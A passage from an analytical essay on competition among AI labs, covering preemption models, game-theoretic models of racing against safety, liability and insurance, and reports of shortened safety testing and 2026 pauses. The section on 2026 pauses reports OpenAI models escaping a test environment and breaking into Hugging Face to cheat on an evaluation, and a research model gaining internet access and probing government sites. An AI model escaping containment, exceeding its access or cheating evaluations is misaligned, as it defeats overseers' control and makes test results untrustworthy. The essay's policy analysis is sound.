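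Uncertainty makes waiting valuable, since a firm that waits can avoid paying for research on a patent that turns out to be worth little. If the patent's value has no upward or downward trend, a firm without a rival starts when that value reaches

β/(β − 1) × (r + h)/h × K, where β = ½ × [1 + √(1 + 8r/σ²)]

r is the interest rate and σ is the yearly volatility of the patent's value. With r and h both at 0.10, the research breaks even when the patent is worth 2K. The factor β/(β − 1) is the extra margin needed to justify giving up the chance to wait. The table applies Weeds' formulas to these numbers.

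| Volatility | No rival: firm starts at | Two rivals: first starts at | Second starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% a year | 4.0K | 2.5K | 4.9K |
| 80% a year | 10K | 15K | 15K |

With moderate uncertainty, the threat of preemption makes the first firm start early, much as in Fudenberg and Tirole's model. With high uncertainty, both rivals wait until the patent is worth 15K, which is longer than a firm would wait on its own. Each holds back because starting would set off a race. If one of them did start, the other would follow as soon as the patent was worth 9.9K, or immediately if it already was. (A second outcome, in which one firm preempts the other, is also possible at 80%, but both firms do worse in it.)

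Weeds compares this to a long-distance race, in which the runners stay together at a moderate pace until one breaks away and the rest start to sprint. To an outsider, the waiting looks like a lack of competition. The sprint can begin without any change in the technology, so a forecast based on performance alone would miss it.

A firm may also wait to learn from a rival's launch. Hoppe describes a model in which the first adopter reveals to everyone whether the technology is profitable. Firms try to preempt each other when success is likely, but when it is unlikely, each would rather let the other take the risk.

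### What happened first in AI

The table sets the main signs of competition beside the crossovers estimated earlier.

| Date | Sign of competition | Crossover |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | OpenAI's founders announce the lab | |
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI | |
| 2021 | Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic | |
| November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT | |
| December 2022 | "Code red" at Google | |
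| January–February 2023 | Microsoft extends its investment by a reported $10 billion; Google announces its chatbot, Bard | |
| March 2023 | OpenAI sells a new GPT-3.5 model at a tenth of the earlier price | |
| Early 2025 | | Hour-long software tasks, on cost |
| August 2025 or earlier | | Self-contained office tasks, on cost |
| December 2025 | "Code red" at OpenAI | Self-contained office tasks, on experts' preference |
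| September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI release top models two days apart | |
| November 2026 | Anthropic undercuts OpenAI's price | |

The office tasks are the first broad measure on which AI overtook people. This happened after the founding of the main labs, the first billion-dollar investments, the launch of ChatGPT, Google's alarm (about 32 months before August 2025) and the first steep price cuts.

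The earliest signs of competition concern the development of AI more than its deployment, because the labs had little to sell. They do look like preemption. In a 2015 email that later became public in a lawsuit, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that if someone was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. But investment alone doesn't show that anyone moved sooner because of rivalry, since an investor with no competitors might also have paid for research in 2019 if the eventual profits looked large enough.

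ChatGPT's launch is closer to a test of when competition intensifies. Google had shown a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but hadn't released it as a general product. It had a profitable search business to protect and a reputation to lose if a chatbot made things up. ChatGPT then attracted an estimated 100 million monthly users in about two months. Within a month of the launch, the press reported a "code red" at Google, although its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later said he hadn't issued one himself. Google announced Bard in February 2023.

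Google moved because OpenAI had moved, which doesn't fit the simple preemption example, where the second firm adopts after ten years regardless of when the first one did. Weeds' model of waiting rivals fits better, as does the idea that the first launch reveals how much demand there is. These two explanations are hard to separate because ChatGPT both started a race and showed that people wanted chatbots.

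Treating web search as the incumbent could make the crossover hypothesis fit Google's reaction to ChatGPT, but choosing that incumbent after seeing the reaction isn't really a prediction. ChatGPT may already have been more useful than a page of links for some questions in 2022. But it often invented facts, and there were no measurements from which anyone could have forecast the date of a crossover.

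OpenAI's "code red" was a response to Google, which had released its strong Gemini 3 model two weeks earlier. At the start of December 2025, Altman sent staff a memo telling them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and put off other projects, including advertising. The alarm came when a rival caught up, as Harris and Vickers' result would suggest. Its timing also matches the hypothesis, since AI overtook professionals at office tasks on experts' preference that same month, but the alarm probably would have come whether or not that was about to happen.

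### Two releases in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Google and Meta also launched models within the same 72 hours, according to The CODEW's *Four AI Models in 72 Hours* (2026). On 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI both launched cheaper models, according to Schoon's *Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI GPT-6 Sol & Luna both launch today* (2026).

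The two top models were very close in ability. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), a French comparison, found them tied at 53 points on the current version of an independent index, although an outdated version had Fable 5.1 ahead by 66 to 61. OpenAI said at the launch that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). The two models were released at nearly the same time, as Harris and Vickers' result would lead one to expect of near-equal rivals.

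Still, a two-day gap isn't strong evidence by itself. If both companies independently released a major model every sixty days, about one OpenAI release in twelve would fall within two days of an Anthropic release, or about one every two years. The second coincidence, three weeks later, makes chance less likely, but both companies might prefer to launch in September.

Neither company could have trained a model in two days. At most, one of them could have announced a nearly ready model early. Even that may have been limited for Astra, because OpenAI released it first to a restricted set of organisations and then to ordinary subscribers over the following days.

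Prices are an equally mixed signal. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), typical work costs about 25% less than with the previous version, a reduction made partly in response to customer complaints. Much of the saving may come from a 75% cut in the price of rereading text that the model has already processed, which Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Two days later, OpenAI priced Astra at two and a half times the rate for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which would be unusual in a price war.

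By November the pressure on prices was clearer. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output, compared with $10 and $50 for Astra. (Tokens are the words and word fragments a model processes.) Fable 5.2 is 80% cheaper for text the model has already processed. Anthropic cut the price both because OpenAI's coding product had been gaining ground through lower prices and because Anthropic wanted faster growth before selling shares to the public.

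List prices also don't show how much a task costs. Le Recul found that Fable 5.1 and Astra had the same price per token, but the same task cost twice as much on one as on the other. Prices can also fall just because models get cheaper to run. To tell whether competition is forcing prices down, an outsider would need to know the profit margin on each model, which labs rarely publish.

OpenAI connected Astra's launch with a crossover. According to *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026), the company said the model probably marks the onset of AGI, which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. If that were right, the burst of releases and price cuts in autumn 2026 would have come at the time Benson and Magee's hypothesis implies. But neither Astra nor the newer models that Epoch AI tested in November met Epoch's standard for an employee.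 These companies were more likely competing intensely before AI met OpenAI's definition.

### What an early start means for the warning

The broad crossover, when AI overtook people at office tasks, came more than two and a half years after Google's alarm, too late to serve as a warning that competition was starting. The software crossover, in early 2025, came about two years after the alarm.

Existing competition might still intensify at the crossover. This can't be settled from the record, because nobody has measured the intensity of competition consistently since 2015. More releases and price cuts are recorded for 2026 than for 2022, but that could partly be because there are more products, more customers and more journalists covering them.

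A forecaster could try to allow for preemption by issuing a warning a fixed time before the expected crossover. In the worked example, the right lead time would be 2.8 years. But it rises to 3.8 years if the earnings of two adopters are 2 a year instead of 4, a difference no outsider could easily observe in advance. With Weeds' high volatility, the warning would have to come after the expected crossover.

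A warning date set by subtracting a few years from the forecast crossover is also only as reliable as the forecast. In 2022, many AI researchers expected AI to take decades to match people at most kinds of work. If the crossover was forecast for the 2050s, a warning date three years earlier would still have been decades away when ChatGPT launched.

Events fit Benson and Magee's second step, from adoption to competition, better than their first. Google reacted within weeks of the rush to ChatGPT, long before AI could do most paid work as well as a person. So far, a rival's successful launch has been a more useful sign of intensifying competition than AI's progress relative to human performance, although a launch gives only a few weeks' notice.

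## Why would competition shorten safety testing, and what could prevent it?

Competition shortens safety testing when a lab expects to lose more by releasing late than by releasing something harmful. A lab with a rival may lose customers while it tests, whereas much of the damage from a harmful release can fall on people who never bought the product.

Suppose another month of testing would cut the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. The accident would do $40 billion of damage, but the lab would pay only $10 billion of it. The extra month is then worth $400 million to society and $100 million to the lab. Without a rival, waiting might cost the lab $50 million in delayed revenue, so it keeps testing. A rival that would win some of its customers raises the cost of waiting to $250 million, so the lab releases the model.

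The lab would also keep testing if it had to pay for all the damage, because the $400 million in damage is more than the $250 million cost of waiting. In this example, the lab cuts testing short only when it has a rival and doesn't have to pay for all the damage. The delay costs society only about $50 million, because the other $200 million is business that moves from one lab to another.

Haste can also spread between labs. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that when one company moves money from safety to speed, its rivals can expect to finish lower in the race, which gives them a reason to do the same. This argument assumes that safety work adds less to speed than other spending would, though it may still add some.

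### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early formal model of this trade-off. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

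A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e measures "enmity", or how much a team minds losing. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

s = μ / (e × n)

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Safety falls as n rises because a team's own carelessness matters only if it wins, which happens one time in n. A small cut in safety raises its chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has.

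The table shows the formulas' results when e is 1 and μ is 2, so that skill can add twice as much to the score as dropping every precaution.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information raises the danger here because it lets the leader work out how little safety it can get away with. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e. If e is 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, accepting an 80% chance of disaster. Taken literally, this makes near ties, like the one between Anthropic's and OpenAI's top models in September 2026, the most dangerous situation.

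However, adding teams can make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Public information can also be safer than private information when enmity is low and skill matters little.

The results depend on teams choosing their safety level once and being unable to react to one another. They also depend on how much teams mind losing, which the model calls e. With five teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, halving e would cut the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on this part of the model. A windfall clause is a promise to share very large profits, which would make a rival's victory less bad for the losers.

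In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm has a budget instead of a safety level. It divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. They find that when a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, the firms keep racing even though reaching their goal has a negative expected value.

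Firms stay in the race because a catastrophe would hit them even if they quit, and quitting would give up their chance of winning, as Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. The model also implies that limiting computing power doesn't always help. When there are only a few firms, giving each of them more resources can make the race safer, because they put some of the extra into safety.

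### Does the size of the catastrophe matter?

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the prospect of a larger catastrophe won't make labs more careful if the catastrophe would harm every competitor equally.

In Tan's model, two players can each deploy an AI worth V at a cost of I. It is safe with probability π. If it isn't, both players lose D. The player that deploys second gets a share S of the value. The payoffs are

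first to deploy: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

second: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The catastrophe term, (1 − π) × D, is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a player compares them. Suppose V is $30 billion, I is $10 billion, π is 80% and S is 10%:

| Cost of a catastrophe to each player | Expected payoff from deploying first | From letting the rival deploy first |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | −$8.4 billion | −$17.6 billion |
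| $1,000 billion | −$188.4 billion | −$197.6 billion |

Deploying first is better by $9.2 billion in both rows, even though both players expect to lose money and would be better off if neither deployed. In general, a player prefers to deploy first once V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S) × π), which is $15.6 billion here. With the smaller catastrophe, deployment has a positive expected value only once V exceeds $41.7 billion. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", which widens as D grows.

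The result requires a player to believe that if it holds back, its rival will deploy at the same moment and with the same chance of catastrophe. If holding back gave both players more time for safety research, D would matter again.

D also matters if a player thinks its AI is safer than its rival's, but then a larger catastrophe makes the player hurry more. Suppose the second player gets nothing, D is $100 billion, and a lab thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75% chance. The value above which the lab prefers to deploy first falls from $12.5 billion to $6.25 billion. A lab that worries about catastrophe can therefore have more reason to rush than one that doesn't.

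Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a more hopeful result. In their model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is less than a half.

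Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3. If the other country keeps to the normal pace, accelerating raises a country's expected reward by

(0.5 − x) × (A − B)

which is 12. If c is below 12, each country accelerates whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. If c is above 12, neither gains by accelerating first, so mutual restraint is stable. A large enough catastrophe does deter them.

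The main difference between the two models is that Tan assumes the race is already under way and the rival will deploy anyway, while Abraham and colleagues allow for a rival that is also holding back. But in their model mutual acceleration is also stable, however large c is, because a country that slows down alone still incurs c and is less likely to come first. Each side therefore needs a reason to believe the other will hold back. The LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* lets readers enter their own probability of catastrophe, which is sensible because so much depends on that estimate.

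### How much could a common rule slow the race?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the effect of competition. In the model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The race runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the future value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize, and each month of lead improves a lab's odds of winning it.

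A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much arriving early improves the odds of winning, and π is now the prize's share of the industry's final value. With Gan's numbers, the requirement is 8.3 percentage points of hazard a month. If a rule sets the same research share for every lab, no lab can get ahead, so the requirement falls to r, or 0.25 points.

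Gan's headline comparison is that the racing labs take 18 months and would take 69 under the common rule. These figures have different origins:

| | Racing labs | Common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the race | 18 months (assumed) | 69 months (calculated) |
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% (assumed) | 6% (calculated) |
| Computing power spent on capability research | 50% (assumed) | 0.06% (calculated) |

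The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore shows how far the labs would slow down for their joint benefit if these assumptions were right, not that competition produces an 18-month race. At 0.06%, they would almost stop capability research and wait for safety research to advance.

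The 69-month figure also depends on the labs accepting a delay of any length under the rule. If the rule could delay the finish by at most a year, its best version would take 30 months and leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

If the race carried a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule would lower it to 3.8%. If the chance is below about 12%, no value of κ makes racing labs spend half their computing power on research. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%, which would be too low for the model to work as designed. But a full-speed race should be riskier than the average future those researchers had in mind, so the comparison isn't exact.

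The variations on the main case are more useful than the headline, because they show which changes would help:

| Change to the three-lab race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Two labs instead of three | 53% |
| Four or five labs | 81% |
| One lab slows to the common-rule pace alone | 57% |
| Every lab spends 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% | 54% |
| Common rule on research | 6% |

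When one lab slows down alone, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, so the lab achieves about a quarter of what the common rule would. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that a credible commitment by one firm slows the others. In Gan's model, though, a modest slowdown can make rivals speed up if the prize is small relative to what every surviving lab keeps.

Requiring more safety work has a similar weakness, because labs respond by moving faster. When every lab spends 25% of its computing power on safety, moving quickly becomes less dangerous, so the labs raise their research share from 50% to 75%. If safety research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63% if the labs kept their old pace, but they would speed up, so it would fall only to 66%. If real labs behaved this way, longer tests would still reduce risk, but by less than they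 would if the labs didn't speed up.

In this model, if every lab published its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. In practice, labs would keep some findings private, and foreign rivals would read the ones they published.

### When can rivals hold back together?

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered, "I think so." Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with this exchange and ask why such a pause is hard to arrange.

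In their model, two firms develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Going further increases a firm's profit and also the hazard of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where

growth in own profit if the rival stood still = hazard of disaster

For example, suppose further development would raise a firm's profit at a rate of 0.20 a year while its rival stood still. Both firms will have stopped by the time the hazard reaches 0.20 a year, which is about an 18% chance of disaster within a year. They can stop that early because each knows the other will see it stop and then stop too. The risk is still alarmingly high because, when the firms weigh a disaster, they count only the loss of their own profits.

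If a firm is slow to learn that its rival has stopped, the rival may fall far behind before the firm reacts. Both firms may therefore race until a disaster occurs. They may also do so if each strongly suspects that the other would never stop. Detecting a stop faster usually helps, but when trust is moderate it can make things worse at first, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped.

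Real labs can slow down and later speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, allow for this, and add safety research that advances at a fixed fraction g of the labs' top speed. There is no danger while capabilities stay level with safety or below it. A lab's own development raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's development lowers it at a rate β. If the hazard is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

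lower cutoff = (1 − g) × (α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g) × α

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth the labs would get if both raced instead of keeping pace with safety. The upper cutoff is the profit growth a lab would lose if it slowed down while its rival raced.

For example, suppose α is 0.20 a year, β is 0.15 and g is one half. If the hazard is below 2.5% a year, the labs can't sustain restraint. Between 2.5% and 10%, both racing and restraint are stable. Above 10%, racing at every stage is unstable, because a lab would gain by slowing down even if its rival kept racing. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. Raising g to three quarters, for instance, halves both cutoffs.

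Labs can also hide their progress in unreleased models, which Fudenberg and Koh represent with a lag between developing a capability and deploying it. During the lag, a lab that breaks an understanding can build a lead before its rival notices. In the illustration, with a discount rate of 0.10 a year, the longest lag at which restraint survives is:

| Hazard when capabilities are ahead of safety | Longest lag |
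|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | 2 months |
| 3% a year | 11 months |
| 5% a year | 4.7 years |

With these invented numbers, a four-month lag, like the one with Claude Mythos, would undermine restraint at a hazard of 2.6% but not at 3%. Outside evaluators who can see a lab's internal models would shorten the lag, so a lab has a selfish reason to give them access if its rivals do the same.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes races more dangerous, but the teams in their model learn about one another's capabilities and then make a single decision. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, labs keep watching one another and can respond to a rival's acceleration by speeding up too, so information helps them enforce restraint. A public ranking of models, without a way to see how labs develop and test them, could do more to make the race dangerous than to help labs enforce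 restraint.

### Customers, courts and insurers

These models mostly leave out AI buyers, but buyers can give labs a reason to test more. In the earlier example, where a company tries AI before paying a person $200, raising the AI's success rate from 70% to 80% lowers the average cost of a task from $110 to $90. A lab that achieves this by finding and fixing failures can therefore charge up to $20 more per task, and a rival that skips this work may lose customers.

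The incentive applies only to some kinds of testing. The company saves nothing by spending a month checking whether the model would help a stranger build a biological weapon. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) similarly distinguishes accidents that harm a product's users from accidents that harm outsiders. Market forces discourage accidents that harm users, and small accidents generally, fairly well, but they are much weaker against catastrophes that harm outsiders.

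Courts could fill part of this gap by holding labs liable. Tan proposes a liability that falls only on the player that deploys, so that it no longer cancels out. In the example with a $100 billion catastrophe, a liability of $200 billion would raise the value at which a player prefers to deploy first from $15.6 billion to about $78 billion. Sharing the prize could also work. If the second player received 40% of the value instead of 10%, no player would deploy at an expected loss.

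But a lab can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a lab with assets of $50 billion takes a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the lab's expected payment is only $50 million, a twentieth as much. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". Tan acknowledges that nobody would collect anything after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts.

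Compulsory insurance would make the lab pay in advance, through its premiums. Suppose the law made the lab in the opening example liable for all $40 billion and required it to insure that amount. An extra month of testing would reduce the expected claim by $400 million. If the insurer could observe the testing and lowered the premium by that much, the lab would do the extra testing, because waiting costs it only $250 million. If the insurer couldn't tell how well the lab had tested, the premium wouldn't change, and the lab would have even less reason to test than without insurance.

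Insurers can monitor their customers, set conditions and refuse cover, but they have sometimes underpriced risks to win business from one another. Trout therefore recommends a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the labs it covers, with a legal requirement to insure specifically against catastrophes. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research. The proposal would give the labs a reason to check on one another, but an insurer they all own could also be too lenient with them.

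### What would a crossover change?

None of these models includes an incumbent that AI overtakes in the market. Gan's race begins and ends at points where AI matches or surpasses human researchers, but the labs' payoffs don't include revenue from customers. Tan's model comes closest, because a player deploys when the value of AI rises above a threshold, and a crossover could raise the value above it.

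In the other models, one can still ask what would happen if a crossover made the prize larger:

| Model | What makes the players hurry |
|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | A larger loss when a rival wins (e) |
| Abraham and colleagues | A larger difference between first and second place (A − B) |
| Gan | A larger share of the industry's value going to the winner (π) |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Faster profit growth from a lab's own development (α) |

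In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 49% when the prize makes up a quarter of the industry's value, 75% when it makes up half, and 81% when it makes up three quarters. In the illustration based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, raising α from 0.20 to 0.24 would lift the lower cutoff from 2.5% to 4.5% a year. A hazard of 3% would then fall below the cutoff, so restraint that had been stable would break down.

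A crossover doesn't necessarily increase the difference between first and second place, though. If it doubled the value of AI to every lab, behaviour in the models of Armstrong and colleagues, Gan, and Fudenberg and Koh wouldn't change, because a catastrophe would also destroy twice as much. The labs would hurry more only if the new business went disproportionately to whoever was ahead. That is more likely where customers find it hard to switch when a rival releases a better model.

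Revenue earned during the race could also matter. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, with some income in each. If c is 5, the other numbers are as before, and nine rounds out of ten pass without a winner, restraint is stable when it earns at least 0.8 more per round than accelerating alone does. Customers who pay for reliability could supply that difference, but a crossover could remove it if it let hasty labs win a lot of new business.

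Most accidents that testing might prevent would leave the lab in business, and for these the size of the market matters more directly. If a crossover doubled the market in the opening example and changed nothing else, a month's delay would cost the lab $500 million. A month of testing would prevent only $400 million of damage, so even a lab that had to pay for all of it would release early. If wider use of AI also doubled the damage, to $800 million, a fully liable lab would test for the month, but a lab that paid only a quarter of the damage, or $200 million, would still release early.

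## Has safety testing become shorter as AI became more valuable?

Safety testing before release appears to have become much shorter between 2023 and 2025, at least at OpenAI, and some testers still complained of very short deadlines in the summer of 2026. Later that year, with more money at stake than ever, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some of their work for safety reasons. Most of those delays affected training and internal use, so they didn't necessarily give testers more time before a release.

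### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had six months with GPT-4, released in March 2023, but only days with o3, a reasoning model released in April 2025. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought the company should be getting more cautious.

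The Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). That is a decent number for a newspaper story, but readers can't tell how many of them worked on o3. People angry about a deadline are also more likely to call a reporter than people who found it reasonable.

The comparison probably exaggerates the change. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 from scratch and spent much of the six months adjusting the model's behaviour as well as testing it. OpenAI had also shown an early version of o3 in December 2024, about four months before the release, so some people had already seen it before the final few days.

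Tests of early versions, or "checkpoints", can miss changes made to the model afterwards. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of the finished model. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released.

Some evidence suggests that the tests also became less thorough. OpenAI had promised to check how dangerous its models could become if someone trained them further for a harmful purpose, such as making a biological weapon. This requires specially prepared data and outside experts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done it only for older, less capable models. For example, the safety report for o3-mini includes such a result for the older GPT-4o but none for a newer model. This is stronger evidence than the testers' complaints because anyone can check the published report.

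OpenAI said in its defence that it had automated many of its tests. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Safety testing had started to get shorter before o3. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week that May to meet a launch date.

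In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported further complaints that some testers were getting far less time before a release, in some cases days instead of weeks. If OpenAI's testers were already down to days in 2025, either the later complaints concern other labs or other testers, or the windows had grown again in between. Testing time probably didn't fall steadily from six months to a few days.

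OpenAI reports in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it determined on 7 August that Astra, a recent model, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, so its own evaluators had some version of the model for at least 27 days. That is longer than the few days reported for o3, although it doesn't show how much time outside testers had.

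### Safety policies that allow for rivals

The labs also changed their rules for releasing models. On 15 April 2025, four days after the Financial Times story, OpenAI published a revised safety framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

To use the clause, OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. OpenAI would itself judge whether it had met these conditions, but relaxing its safeguards without announcing it would breach its policy. The clause only permits adjustments and doesn't show that OpenAI has ever relaxed a safeguard because of a rival.

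Anthropic already had a similar clause in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was first published in September 2023 and sets out the safeguards the company needs as its models become more dangerous. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version let Anthropic loosen its own restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, extended this to any competitor about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

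The larger change came with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Anthropic dropped language implying that it would pause development if it couldn't keep the risks acceptable. It also stopped promising to adopt some of the strongest future safeguards on its own. For instance, protecting a model from theft by a hostile government became a recommendation for the whole industry.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. And some of the safeguards looked impossible for a single company to put in place alone, including a security standard that the research organisation RAND had described as not currently achievable.

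Anthropic makes the competitive argument more directly in the policy itself. According to Williams and Freund, the company argues that if it slowed down and others didn't, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. They add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

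This is the clearest documentary evidence that competition weakened a safety commitment, because the company gives competition as a reason. But Anthropic gave up a promise about the future and kept its existing safeguards, and Williams and Freund doubted that it would have kept the promise anyway. The new version also requires a public report on risks every three to six months, and commits Anthropic to seriously try to match a rival's better safeguards when the cost is similar. Under either version of the policy, a company could give its testers a week or six months.

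*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that defends the revision, argues that people should judge each change on its merits rather than presume that change is bad. That standard is fair to a company that has learned something, but less reassuring to its competitors. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, labs hold back only if each believes the others will too, and a promise that a lab can withdraw when it becomes burdensome gives the others little reason to believe it will hold back. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July 2026, though frequent revision doesn't by itself mean the rules got weaker.

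### The pauses and delays of 2026

The strongest evidence against a steady decline in caution comes from the second half of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on an evaluation. The early signs that Astra might be at the "Critical" level appeared weeks later.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems and to look for weaknesses by attacking them. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold, and OpenAI also delayed many other tasks involving Astra until engineers had moved them to more secure systems.

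Astra still went on sale 16 days after the announcement. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted at the time that OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing some models to selected partners first and slowing others down, but neither was stopping.

OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's later account. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was the second pause in three months.

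During the second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use, and regulators of aviation and nuclear power have long relied on them. OpenAI wrote that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would move a check from the end of development to the middle. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to anticipate.

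Anthropic announced its own delays on 30 November, after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in September. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's follow-up essay on two of the delays. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. It had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while testing continued.

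The delay that attracted most attention was to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Anthropic postponed this stage for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage that StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces, Amodei says the time is mainly for protecting the model's weights from theft and improving its alignment. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model.)

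Of these three delays, only the pause in general releases clearly postpones public access to a model. The pretraining delay doesn't by itself lengthen the testing window, because evaluators can't test a model that Anthropic hasn't started to train. The delay could still make the eventual model safer.

### How much did the pretraining delay slow Anthropic down?

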